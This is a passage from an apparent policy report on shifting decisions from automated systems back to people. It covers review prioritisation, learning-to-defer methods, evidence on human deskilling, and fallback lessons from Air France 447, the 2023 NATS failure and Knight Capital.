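Reviewers start at the top of the list and stop when their time runs out. In this example, review time affects the order less than stakes do, because a high-stakes claim is worth ten times as much per review as a medium-stakes one. It would stay ahead of the medium-stakes claim unless it took at least ten times as long to review.

Reviewers also change a share *f* of right answers to wrong ones. If those mistakes cost just as much, the value of a minute becomes

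[*ed* − (1 − *e*)*f*]*L*/*m*.

With *f* at 3%, reviewers correct errors in 2.4% of medium claims and introduce errors in 2.9%. The agency would do better to leave medium claims unreviewed and have a second person read the high-stakes ones. It therefore needs to measure *d* and *f*, for example with planted test cases, before it sends reviewers more work.

### Where the ranking can go wrong

The ranking depends on error rates that the agency may not know. If it stops reading low-stakes claims because only 2% go wrong, it will not notice if that rises to 20%. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, analyse this problem in systems that pass some cases to experts. Such a system learns whether its answer was right only if an expert checks it. An overestimate of its accuracy can therefore persist, because the system stops sending experts the cases that would correct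 it. Their method uses an estimate close to the lowest accuracy that the checked cases make plausible, so types of case with few checks go to experts more often.

A benefits agency can get a similar result by setting aside 150 of its 3,000 daily reviews for randomly chosen low-stakes claims. This costs about €3,400 a day, a little over 1% of the saving, because reviewers read 150 fewer medium claims. In a month they would check about 3,000 low-stakes claims, enough to notice a large rise in errors. The agency should also choose the 2,000 medium claims at random, unless it has good evidence about which are riskier. Random selection gives similar applicants the same chance of review and provides a fair sample of medium claims.

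Ranking by money is also unfair to some applicants whose claims are left to the software, because the same sum matters more to some people than to others. The loss may also recur. If the software takes €100 a month from a family, they lose €1,200 in a year, which is more than a mistake on a medium claim would cost them. The agency should count the total loss a fault is likely to cause, give extra weight to applicants with little to fall back on, and let anyone ask for a person to reconsider the result.

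None of this helps if the law requires a person to decide every case of a certain kind. The agency then has to find more people, reduce the number of cases, or let applicants wait.

### Learning to defer

Computer scientists have studied a more detailed version of this choice. In the older approach, called rejection learning, a model hands over to a person the cases it is least certain about. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) point out in *Predict Responsibly* that this ignores who receives them. If a model is bad at recognising an unusual form of skin cancer but the doctor is even worse, the model should keep the case. In their method, learning to defer, the model also considers the person's strengths and weaknesses.

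For example, suppose a clerk has time to review only one of two claims. The software has a 30% chance of being wrong about the first claim, and the clerk has a 25% chance. For the second, the chances are 15% and 3%. Rejection learning sends her the first claim because the software is less certain about it, and her review lowers the chance of an error there by 5 percentage points. Learning to defer sends her the second, where her review lowers it by 12 points.

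Formally, let *s* be 1 if the person decides a case and 0 if the model does. The training process looks for the model and the choices of *s* that make the sum of

(1 − *s*) × (model's loss) + *s* × (person's loss)

over all cases as small as possible. If the person's expected loss is the same on every case, this reduces to rejection learning with a fixed penalty for each case passed on. The method can also take fairness into account. If a judge is biased against a group, a less biased model should pass fewer of that group's cases to the judge. Madras and colleagues tested this with simulated decision-makers, because data on real ones were hard to get.

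The sum is hard to minimise directly when the loss counts mistakes, so programmers train models on a smoother substitute. A poor substitute can lead to the wrong rule even with unlimited data. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, found a consistent substitute, meaning that minimising it leads to the best rule given enough data and a flexible enough model.

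These early methods treat a person's time as unlimited. If one clerk is better than the software and all her colleagues, the best rule sends her every claim. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) adds limits on how many cases each person can take. One model estimates how likely the software is to be right, and a second estimates the same for each reviewer. An assignment program then distributes a whole batch of cases to minimize the expected cost of mistakes without exceeding anyone's limit. The second model needs only one reviewer's answer to each past case, which is all that most offices have.

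This reduced the cost of mistakes by 8.4% on average in simulated fraud detection with nine artificial analysts. The gain is modest compared with the tripling in the agency example, but that example used random selection as its baseline, which is much easier to beat.

Alves and colleagues also warn against training the model and the handover rule together. Joint training focuses the model on the cases it is likely to keep and makes it worse at the ones it is likely to hand over. If reviewers are suddenly unavailable, the model has to decide the cases it handles worst. An agency that expects staff shortages should train the model on all kinds of cases, even those it normally gives to people.

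Reviewers' accuracy can also fall as the day goes on. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, cite a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in a day, more than three times the usual 50. Their method assumes that a person warms up, reaches a peak and then tires, and it uses the person's workload so far to determine whether to send them another case. It was more accurate than earlier methods, but the tests were simulations in which people tired as the method assumes.

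Most methods also learn the handover rule once, from old records, as *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) notes. After a reduction of authority, those records may describe staff who have left or claims that only the software handled. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) lets the rule change as experts join or leave and their accuracy changes, but these changes are again simulated. An agency in trouble should probably begin with a ranking like the one above, which it can calculate in an afternoon, and try these methods once it has data on its own reviewers.

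### When the queue affects the rule

A review is worth less if the applicant has to wait a long time for it. Saketos and colleagues include this cost. In their model, the system should pass a case to an expert only if

*c*(1 − *h*) > *M*(*b*),

where *c* is the cost of a wrong answer, *h* is the chance that the AI's answer is right, and *b* is the number of cases already waiting. *M*(*b*) is the full cost of adding one more case, including the expert's time and the delay to later cases.

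Suppose each working day of delay costs an applicant €2, and the agency reads claims in the order they arrive. With 30,000 claims waiting, a new one waits 10 days, which costs the applicant €20. A medium claim is just worth reviewing, since the review saves €24. With 60,000 waiting, the delay is 20 days and costs €40, so the agency should let the software settle medium claims and review only high-stakes ones.

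Saketos and colleagues tested their method on maths problems and medical exam questions. Taking the queue into account mattered a great deal when experts fell behind, but made no difference when they kept up. The model assumes that experts are always right, so it overstates the value of sending cases to them.

A rule like this is risky for an agency that has just reduced its software's authority. As the queue grows, the rule returns cases to the software, which may still have the fault that led to the reduction. The agency should therefore decide in advance which claims may never go back automatically, however long the queue gets. If reviewers can't handle even those claims, the agency needs to change something other than the ranking.

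### Slower intake, provisional payment and reserve staff

One option is to accept fewer cases. Waymo can take cars off the road, and British air traffic managers restricted flights when their planning system failed in 2023. A benefits agency can't turn away people who need money, but it can postpone work that it schedules itself. If 4,000 of its 10,000 daily claims are annual renewals, it could extend those awards by six months and leave reviewers with 6,000 claims a day. It should spread out the new renewal dates so that the postponed renewals don't all come due alongside those already scheduled.

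Provisional payment makes waiting less harmful. Suppose an applicant asks for €250 a month and has to wait two months for a reviewer, and the agency pays her €150 a month in the meantime. If her claim succeeds, the agency pays the remaining €200. If it fails, the agency has spent €300 that it may not recover. If seven in ten such claims succeed, this costs the agency at most €90 per applicant on average. The agency should say at the start whether it will ask for the money back if a claim fails, because an unexpected debt can do as much harm as a wrongful refusal. There is no equivalent of provisional payment for a car waiting at a junction.

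Reserve staff are the most direct remedy for a surge. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, calls for backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. Waymo already has more than 100 specialists on call for its most serious incidents, but it does not say that they answer requests from its cars.

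A California bill would require operators to have at least one remote assistant or driver on duty for every five passenger vehicles at all times, according to the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 1246* (2026). The bill had passed three Senate committees by mid-May 2026. A fleet of 3,000 would need 600 people on duty instead of 70. The ratio is easy to check, but most of those people would have little to do on an ordinary day, and a company whose cars rarely needed help would have to hire as many as one whose cars needed it constantly. San Francisco's transportation agency wants emergency plans that grow with the fleet and that companies test in exercises with the city. This seems better suited to rare surges, if the exercises include thousands of simulated requests arriving at once.

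An agency can build a reserve more cheaply from people who normally do other work. Suppose 200 employees in other departments each review claims for one day a month. Together they spend about as much time as 10 full-time employees, and they clear 6,000 claims a month while they practise. If they all reviewed claims at once in an emergency, they could add 6,000 reviews a day to the usual 3,000, which would almost cover the agency's entire intake. This assumes that people who review claims once a month are as quick and careful as those who do it every day, which the agency should test before relying on them.

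## Do people keep the skills needed to take over?

A reserve of 200 part-time reviewers is useful only if they can still judge a claim without help, and the same is true of clerks who work beside the software every day. The psychologist Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation itself gradually weakens this ability.

### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge wrote mainly about people who supervise industrial processes and take over when the automatic controls fail. Her argument has four main premises:

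1. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave people the rest, including taking over after a failure.
2. People learn a skill by using it and seeing the results, and lose it if they stop.
3. Automation removes most of the occasions for using it.
4. When people have to take over, something has usually gone wrong, so the work is harder than normal.

People therefore have the least practice when they take over, which is when they need the most skill. For example, a practised operator moves a process to a new level in a few smooth steps. An operator who has only watched the controls for a year may overshoot, and then can't tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault in the plant or from his last correction.

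Bainbridge also pointed out that the first operators of an automated plant had usually run it by hand, and that later operators would not have their skills.

Researchers have tested one premise, that unused skills fade, much more than the others. Another premise, that takeovers are harder than normal work, doesn't always hold in an office. If a court strikes down the heating-allowance software, the clerks get every claim back, and most of those are easy. They will struggle more with the number of claims than with their difficulty. But if the office takes the software off only the claims it handles badly, the clerks do get the hard ones.

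### What airline pilots remember

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different parts of the automation switched off. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 hours of flying experience. Only two ever practised with all the automatic flight controls off, but the group's hand flying was mostly sound. When the pilots flew the arrival by hand from the basic instruments, they went off course on one of 48 assigned courses.

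The pilots did much worse at the thinking that goes with flying. None practised navigating without the flight computer, and only one got through the arrival, the approach and an abandoned landing without a significant error. Seven misjudged where they should have abandoned the landing, and three descended below the minimum altitude.

The researchers also introduced instrument faults and disabled the warnings. When an altimeter lagged, all 16 pilots said something was wrong, but the five who didn't check the other altimeters all strayed from their assigned altitude. When every airspeed reading was false, as happened before Air France 447 crashed, all but one pilot flew slowly enough to set off the stall warning.

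Casner and colleagues tested each pilot only once, so they couldn't measure how much skill anyone had lost. They cite a 1971 experiment in which pilots trained to proficiency and then stopped flying for four months. Those pilots kept most of their hand-eye skills but got significantly worse at recalling procedures, doing mental calculations and similar tasks. Together, the two studies are fairly good evidence that pilots' thinking skills fade before their hand-eye skills.

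That is a problem for a benefits office, where nearly all the work is thinking. After a year of approving the software's answers, a clerk may still move through a file quickly but no longer notice that the wage record is for a different month.

Pilots whose thoughts wandered more while they flew made more navigation errors. Paying close attention to the automation may preserve skill, but attentive pilots may have been better navigators to begin with.

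### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, and an AI system can mark possible growths on the screen. A common measure of the doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies that find at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer).

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares colonoscopies by 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced AI. After its introduction, the AI was on for some days and off for others. The comparison covers only examinations done without AI, 795 from the three months before its introduction and 648 from the three months after. The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Allowing for chance, the true fall could be anywhere from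 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

This was an observational study, and other things changed too. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study nearly doubled. Busier doctors may look less carefully. The detection rate with AI switched on was 25.3%, also below the old rate. A heavier workload or a change in patients could explain that at least as well as a loss of skill, though the gap could also be due to chance.

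The number of adenomas found per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, or about 20%, which is nearly the same proportion as the fall in the detection rate, though it just missed the usual threshold for significance. This weakens another objection to the evidence of skill loss. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports critics' point that secondary measures such as this one did not fall significantly, and finds this hard to reconcile with real skill loss.

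In a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that doctors who rely on AI to spot growths may shift their attention to other parts of the examination. They consider this harmless as long as the hospital preserves the skills it needs when the AI is absent or wrong. In a reply printed with the letter, three of the study's researchers say they designed the study to generate hypotheses, not to settle the question.

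Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). They measured the share of colonoscopies that found a polyp of at least 5 mm, so their percentages aren't directly comparable with the Polish ones.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
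|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group changed significantly between the first phase and the last. The result for experienced doctors is still compatible with a fall of roughly 5 percentage points, to about 23%, which would be nearly as large as the 6-point loss measured in Poland. These doctors also gained nothing from the AI, and removing a tool has little effect on people who never relied on it.

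Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may be temporary. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. If they are right, an office that leaves its software in charge of some claims and has clerks decide the rest unaided is more like the Polish case, and one that switches the software off is more like the Norwegian one. The Norwegian averages also cover months of work, so they might not show poor performance in the first week, when a fallback matters most.

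However, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) studied a centre with AI in only half its rooms and found no decline in unaided detection over three years. An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, notes that developers of the AI system were on the study team. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, found direct clinical evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. Skill loss among experienced professionals is therefore plausible but not well established, and nobody knows how fast it happens.

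### Experiments with AI assistants

Randomised experiments avoid the problem of changing patients and workloads, but most last less than an hour. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave people fraction problems, let some use an AI assistant, and then removed it without warning. In the better controlled of two such experiments, with 585 people, those who had used the assistant solved 71% of the last three problems, compared with 77% for the others.

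Most of the harm was among people who had asked for answers outright. They solved 65%, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%. People chose how to use the assistant, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The result probably reflects lost effort or lost practice more than lost skill, since people don't forget fractions in 15 minutes. But an office whose software fails will have to rely on people in much the same state.

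A newcomer may never acquire the skill. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, uses "deskilling" only for the loss of a skill that someone once had. It describes this as the most visible kind of failure, because earlier assessments show what the person used to be able to do. A clerk who joined after the software arrived has no earlier assessment for comparison.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, had 52 software developers complete two tasks with an unfamiliar programming library. Those with an AI assistant scored 17% lower on a quiz afterwards and weren't significantly faster. Their scores seemed to depend heavily on how they used the assistant. Developers who asked for explanations, or otherwise worked to understand the code, averaged 65% to 86%, depending on their approach, while those who left most of the writing or debugging to the AI averaged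 24% to 39%.

Other experiments found the opposite. Contractor and Reyes found that students given access to an assistant did better on a later test they took without it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) puts the gain at 0.27 standard deviations, most of which lasted a week. Lira (2025) found that practising writing with AI improved people's unaided writing a day later.

So AI assistance can also teach. But clerks at step 3 get a finished answer to approve, which resembles the way of using AI that was associated with poor learning. In *Resume-ing Control* (2026), an interview study of recruiters, some junior staff feared that they couldn't do parts of their job without AI. Recruiting is closer than flying to a benefits clerk's work, because recruiters also judge applicants from files, but interviews are weak evidence of what people can do.

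### Files, contacts and written procedures

Skilled clerks can still fail to take over if their office has lost organisational knowledge, which practice at deciding claims won't restore. For example, the paper checklist may describe last year's rules, the one person at the tax office who answered questions by telephone may have retired, and the software may store its case notes in a format that only it can open.

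There is much less evidence on this loss, and the most relevant studies are of programmers. In 12 of the 13 interviews in *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), interviewees described junior developers who no longer asked senior colleagues routine technical questions because AI answered them. The juniors still asked about business rules and the project's conventions, so at least some local knowledge was still passing between people.

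AI may prompt people to write down what they know about doing their jobs. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) surveyed 331 developers at Microsoft and found that they were turning unwritten know-how into instructions for AI. A benefits office could do the same in plain language, so that a clerk can follow the instructions when the software is off.

### What practice costs and whether it works

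Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them simulator practice if managers found that idea laughable. (She knew of a plant where operators switched to manual at night unless managers were there.)

She gave no costs, but the housing-grant office can estimate its own. Suppose it has ten clerks, its software settles 9,000 claims a year, and a clerk's time costs €40 per claim.

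| Practice | Unaided claims per clerk each year | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Clerks decide 5% of the software's claims | 45 | €18,000 |
| The office switches the software off for two days | About 7 | About €2,900 |
| Clerks don't see the software's answer on half of the 1,000 claims they already decide | 50 | Little, since they read these files anyway |

Hiding the answer is the cheapest option, but it covers only claims over €5,000, and the clerks would have to take over the smaller ones. The two-day drill gives each clerk very little practice, but it tests things the other options don't, such as whether the checklist is current and whether anyone can still get into the tax records. An office probably needs the drill and some regular unaided work. It should rotate that work among all ten clerks, even if two specialists would do it faster.

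Regular practice also has a downside for applicants. If clerks get 5% of these claims wrong and the software gets 2% wrong, clerks will make about 14 more mistakes than the software would on the 450 claims in the first row. The office can avoid many of these by comparing the clerk's answer with the software's before it sends the letter, as at step 4. The clerk also finds out when she was wrong, and Bainbridge thought this kind of knowledge developed only through use and feedback.

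Direct evidence that any of this works is weak. Seven of the 16 pilots said their airline training at least sometimes included puzzling instrument readings, and they handled the faults no better than the other nine. Casner and colleagues suggest that such training may cover only a few familiar failures. The study may also have been too small to detect a modest benefit. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduled periods of work with the AI off, but they cite no trial of this.

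Drills should therefore vary. If the office rehearses the same power cut every spring, its clerks will mainly learn to handle power cuts. Bainbridge noted that nobody can simulate an unknown fault, and that training for extreme situations should teach general strategies instead. For clerks, this could mean deciding old claims in which someone has planted a wrong wage record or removed a page.

Someone also has to update the manual procedures whenever the rules change, which probably takes a few days a year. The office can check the updated procedures by asking a new employee to decide 20 old claims using only those procedures.

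### What to measure before relying on people

The office should measure how well clerks decide claims with the software off, because their results with it on may not reflect their own skill. In a logic-puzzle experiment reported in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help did worse once it was gone. Ideally, the office would take its first measurement before the software arrives, since it can't recover a baseline later. Van de Sande and colleagues propose that hospitals audit performance with and without AI as separate indicators, and the office could do the same once the software is in use.

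Detecting a decline takes a fair number of claims. If the clerks' error rate doubled from 5% to 10%, comparing 450 claims handled unaided in each of two years would detect the change about four times in five. Ten claims per clerk would reveal almost nothing. The test should measure whether clerks reached the right outcome, rather than just whether they noticed a problem, because all 16 pilots noticed the lagging altimeter and most still strayed from their altitude.

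Offices could copy the design of *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, a registered trial. Junior and expert lawyers draft and criticise documents with and without AI, then repeat the tasks three months later. Raters mark the work without knowing how each lawyer produced it. Separate results for junior staff matter because an average across all staff can hide a group that never learned the work.

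The office should also count how many clerks are ready to take over now. Aviation rules let a pilot who hasn't flown for almost two years fly in good visibility without passengers, but a pilot flying on instruments must have flown within the past six months. The office could likewise count a clerk as part of the fallback only if she has decided, say, 20 claims unaided in the past six months and gotten nearly all of them right. If only six of the ten clerks qualify, a fallback planned for 100 claims a week can safely handle about 60.

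## What have aviation, driving and finance learned from sudden returns to human control?

When a benefits office takes claims back from its software, its clerks usually have days to settle each one. A pilot may have to take over an aircraft within seconds, and a trading firm can lose millions of dollars a minute while its staff look for a fault. Investigators have reconstructed several of these sudden handovers in detail, including what the people taking control lacked.

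### How Airbus flight controls step down

When the pilots of an Airbus A330 move the sidestick, computers translate the movement into positions for the control surfaces. The rules for this translation are called a control law. BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), the French investigators' account of the Air France 447 crash, describes three main laws. They differ most in how they protect against a stall, in which the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift.

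| Law | What the sidestick does | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Tells the computers how hard to pull up or how fast to roll | The computers limit pitch, bank, speed and the angle of the wings to the air, so the aircraft can't stall even with the stick fully back |
| Alternate | Works as before in pitch, but in one version moves the roll surfaces directly | Fewer limits, and only a warning against a stall |
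| Direct | Moves all the surfaces directly | No limits, but the stall warning remains |

The computers can switch from normal law to alternate law when their airspeed data appear unreliable. They have three measurements and normally use the middle one. If one strays too far from the others, they drop it and average the remaining two. If those two then disagree too much, the computers reject both and switch to alternate law. They also switch if the airspeed they are using falls by more than 30 knots in one second.

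Each step gives the pilots more control and the computers less, but the loss of airspeed data also disconnects the autopilot and the automatic engine control. The pilots therefore have to take over steering and thrust just as the aircraft loses some of its protection, which makes the sequence an imperfect model for reducing authority gradually.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, ice crystals probably blocked the airspeed probes of an A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. The autopilot disconnected at 2:10:05, and the aircraft hit the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes later, killing everyone on board.

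The engines and control surfaces were working normally. Even in alternate law, the aircraft would have nearly held level flight without anyone moving the stick forward or back. It needed small roll corrections and slightly more thrust. The left display showed the wrong airspeed for only 29 seconds, and the right display for at most 61 seconds.

Instead, the co-pilot at the controls made large corrections in roll and pulled the nose up sharply. The aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet per minute and lost speed. A stall warning sounded briefly, then came on again 46 seconds after the autopilot disconnected and sounded continuously for 54 seconds. Neither co-pilot mentioned it. The captain, who had been resting, returned after about a minute and a half, when the aircraft had already stalled.

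The computers had detected that the airspeeds disagreed, but the crew received no message saying so. The cockpit screen listed the consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot and the change to alternate law. It gave a maximum speed but no minimum, which may have suggested that the danger was flying too fast. A different alarm sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the long stall warning.

The flight director, a pair of crossbars on the pilots' display that show where to steer, made things worse. The crossbars disappeared when the data failed and came back by themselves, at times showing a nose-up command. BEA thinks the co-pilot probably tried to follow them. Air France's procedure for unreliable airspeed included switching the crossbars off, but this crew never began the procedure.

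The stall warning also stopped whenever the measured speed fell below 60 knots, because the computers then treated the wing-angle readings as invalid. When the co-pilot lowered the nose, which was the right response, the readings became valid and the warning started again. At least twice he reacted by pulling the nose up, and the warning stopped.

The problem went beyond these two pilots. The investigators compared 17 similar events and found that other crews had rarely used the procedure either, and that many had doubted the stall warning. Those flights didn't end in disaster, so the fault didn't make a crash inevitable, but they showed that crews could not be relied on to respond as the safety plan assumed. The airline, Airbus and the authorities had considered the risk under control partly because a procedure existed.

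Fading skills can't fully explain the crash, because neither co-pilot had trained for unreliable airspeed at high altitude. In their simulator session on this failure, they knew the scenario in advance and saw none of the messages that appeared on the real flight. BEA recommended regular practice in recovering from stalls, including at high altitude. It also asked regulators to consider requiring a display of the wings' angle to the oncoming air.

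### How long a driver needs

A car that drives itself on some roads may issue a takeover request, a signal telling the driver to resume control. The driver then has a limited time before the car reaches an obstacle or a situation its software can't handle. In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies of how long drivers took to brake, steer or press a button after the request or after the hazard appeared. The studies had 4,556 participants in total.

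The average was 2.72 seconds, during which a car at 130 km/h travels about 98 metres. Averages in individual experiments ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The table shows what made the biggest difference when researchers compared two conditions within a study.

| Comparison | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available before the limit | +1.35 seconds |
| Holding a phone or other device | +1.33 seconds |
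| Eyes closed beforehand, compared with staying alert | +1.19 seconds |
| Second takeover, compared with the first | −1.00 second |
| A signal with sound, compared with a visual signal alone | −1.41 seconds |

The results for closed eyes and sound come from five or fewer studies each, so they are less certain than the others.

A slow takeover can still be a good one. Drivers with more time often use it to check their mirrors or sit up properly. In one experiment, drivers given a 60-second countdown took over after about 20 seconds. Drivers given very short deadlines sometimes reacted quickly but braked or steered dangerously.

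Safety depends more on the slowest drivers than on the average, and the data are less informative about them. Conditions with longer average times also had much more variation between drivers, and the averages left out people who never reacted. Only five of the studies used a real car. Zhang and colleagues warn against using their results to decide how many seconds are safe. They recommend that designers give drivers enough time and prepare them to take over, rather than invent new kinds of alert.

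UN Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane keeping, in which a car steers and controls its speed within a motorway lane while the driver does something else. Amendments in 2022 allowed these systems to operate at up to 130 km/h. The car must keep driving after it asks the driver to take over. If the driver doesn't respond, the car begins a minimum risk manoeuvre, normally no sooner than ten seconds after the request. It slows down, usually in its lane, and switches on its hazard lights. After a severe failure, the car may begin the manoeuvre immediately.

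Such a manoeuvre ends in a stable state, usually with the car stopped, which engineers call a minimal risk condition. Some risk remains, since another driver can hit a car that has stopped on a motorway, and robotaxis that stopped during San Francisco's blackout got in the way of an ambulance. But a car with this function has a fallback if its driver fails to take over, and Air France 447 had nothing comparable for its crew.

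### One flight plan stops the UK's system

Air traffic controllers usually have more time than drivers, because they receive flight plans hours in advance. Even so, on 28 August 2023 the UK's air traffic control company, NATS (En Route), couldn't repair its flight planning system before it had to restrict flights. The failure affected more than 700,000 passengers and others. *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), by an independent panel for the Civil Aviation Authority, explains why NATS couldn't repair the system in time.

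The failure began with a valid plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. A European service added waypoints to the plan, as usual, and sent it to the UK. The UK software looked for the point where the flight would leave British airspace. It rejected the first two candidates because they weren't in the airline's original plan. Then it tried DVL, the code for Deauville in France, and found a match in the original plan, where DVL stood for Devil's Lake in North Dakota.

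The flight therefore seemed to leave British airspace before entering it. The software treated this as a critical error and disconnected itself to keep corrupt data from reaching controllers. A backup took over, but it ran the same software, received the same plan and disconnected itself too. The sequence took about 20 seconds.

The software had already processed more than 15 million plans without this problem. By the 3/*n* rule, even a perfect record of that length doesn't rule out a failure rate of one in five million plans. The company had told the manufacturer that the software must handle duplicate waypoint names, but the programmers left out the logic to do so, and neither company's tests caught the omission.

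Staff could still enter plans by hand, but only about 60 an hour, compared with about 800 for the software at a typical busy time. The main control centre had seven terminals for manual entry, because staff normally used them to correct the few plans the software rejected. A second centre also had terminals, but its staff hadn't trained to enter full plans.

Controllers had four hours of stored data. The data gradually went out of date as flights changed route, speed or height, so staff used the terminals mainly to update flights already in the air. The company estimated that it would have to restrict traffic after about two hours, however much data it had stored. It limited flights to 360 an hour at 11:00, 60 at 12:20 and 30 at 13:00. The last restrictions ended at 18:03.

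The panel found no reports of safety incidents directly caused by the failure. The fallback therefore kept aircraft safe, but it did very little to keep flights running. The panel estimated the total cost at £75 million to £100 million.

### Why the repair took hours

The air traffic company didn't call the software's manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, until more than four hours after the failure. Frequentis Comsoft estimates that it found the solution within 30 minutes of the call.

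The faulty plan was still at the front of a queue, so every time engineers reconnected the software, it received the same plan and disconnected again. The on-site engineers knew many systems but none in great depth. The engineer with more specialised knowledge was on call at home because of a public holiday. After remote attempts failed, that engineer needed an hour and a half to reach the site. The company's procedures delayed the call to a design expert until more than three hours after the failure, and that expert didn't recognise the fault message. No single person was in charge of the incident.

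An immediate call to the manufacturer might have prevented most of the disruption. That isn't certain, because the engineers had ruled out several causes before the call, which made the manufacturer's job easier. But a rule to call after 30 minutes would have had almost no downside.

The company estimated that about 200 extra staff could restore 80% of the software's capacity by hand during the seven busiest months, at £10.75 million a year. Even if the extra staff had prevented the entire loss, they would have paid for themselves only if such a failure happened at least once every seven to nine years. The company also expected manual entry to cause more typing errors. The panel accepted that manual entry on this scale wasn't justified.

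The panel instead recommended reviewing ways to keep more flights moving during a failure and having more skilled engineers on site at busy times. It also asked the company to review its software checks and explain which backups use different software from the main system. According to The Independent (2024), the panel also recommended warning airlines and airports earlier.

According to the CAA's *Final Status Update on CAP3193 Recommendations* (2026), all 34 recommendations are complete or part of continuing work. This doesn't show how many flight plans staff could process by hand today, because a company can complete a review of its contingency arrangements without adding capacity.

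### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012 the US trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of an error that lasted about 45 minutes. The SEC, the US securities regulator, traced the loss to a software update in its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. A technician installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth. The new code reused a setting that had once activated a program called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but never deleted it, so orders with that setting started it again on the eighth server.

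Power Peg originally stopped sending orders once it had bought or sold enough shares. In 2005 Knight moved the function that counted them and didn't retest the program. As a result, 212 customer orders in 2012 set off millions of orders to the market. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it would have to buy back.

Knight's staff had some warning before the market opened, when an internal system sent 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

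After the market opened, senior staff saw large positions building up in one account. The account had a $2 million limit, but the monitoring screen didn't show the limit, and nothing stopped the router when the account exceeded it. Since the account held positions from several sources, staff couldn't quickly tell where the new ones came from. They had no procedure for this kind of incident and left the router connected while they looked for the cause. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which made the problem worse.

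A federal rule already required brokers to have controls that block erroneous orders and orders above set financial limits. Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle charges in the SEC's first enforcement action under the rule (SEC, 2013). The penalty was small compared with Knight's trading loss, which already gave other firms a strong reason to install automatic limits.

### What a trading halt does differently

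Trading halts across the whole market start automatically, so nobody has to notice a problem first. US exchanges halt share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if it falls 13%, unless the fall comes late in the day. If it falls 20%, they close for the rest of the day. The 7% rule stopped trading four times in March 2020.

A trading halt stops people as well as computers, so nobody has to take over the computers' work. Traders can use the time to check their systems and decide what to do next. Knight Capital's staff, by contrast, had to look for the fault while the router kept trading.

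These halts wouldn't have stopped Knight, whose error did not push the whole market down because it was buying some stocks and selling others. Exchanges now also pause trading in individual stocks after sharp price moves, which fits Knight's problem better. The most direct protection would have been to compare the number of shares the router had traded with the number customers had ordered.

A known threshold can also change people's behaviour. Critics of trading halts argue that investors rush to sell before a halt locks them in. In January 2016 China introduced halts at falls of 5% and 7%, closed its markets early on two of the first four trading days, and then suspended the rule. Prices might have fallen anyway, and the two thresholds were unusually close together. But a benefits office that announces on Wednesday that clerks will take over on Monday may also see a rush of applications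 before then.

### Switching while the system can still recover

The computer scientist Lui Sha described a way to combine a complex program with a simple fallback in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). His design, known as the simplex architecture, has a complex controller that performs better, a simple one that is more reliable, and a safety check that switches between them (University of Illinois lecture slides, *Simplicity to Control Complexity*). Crenshaw (2008), who wrote her doctoral thesis under Sha, describes the aim as getting the complex program's features while keeping the simple program's safety.

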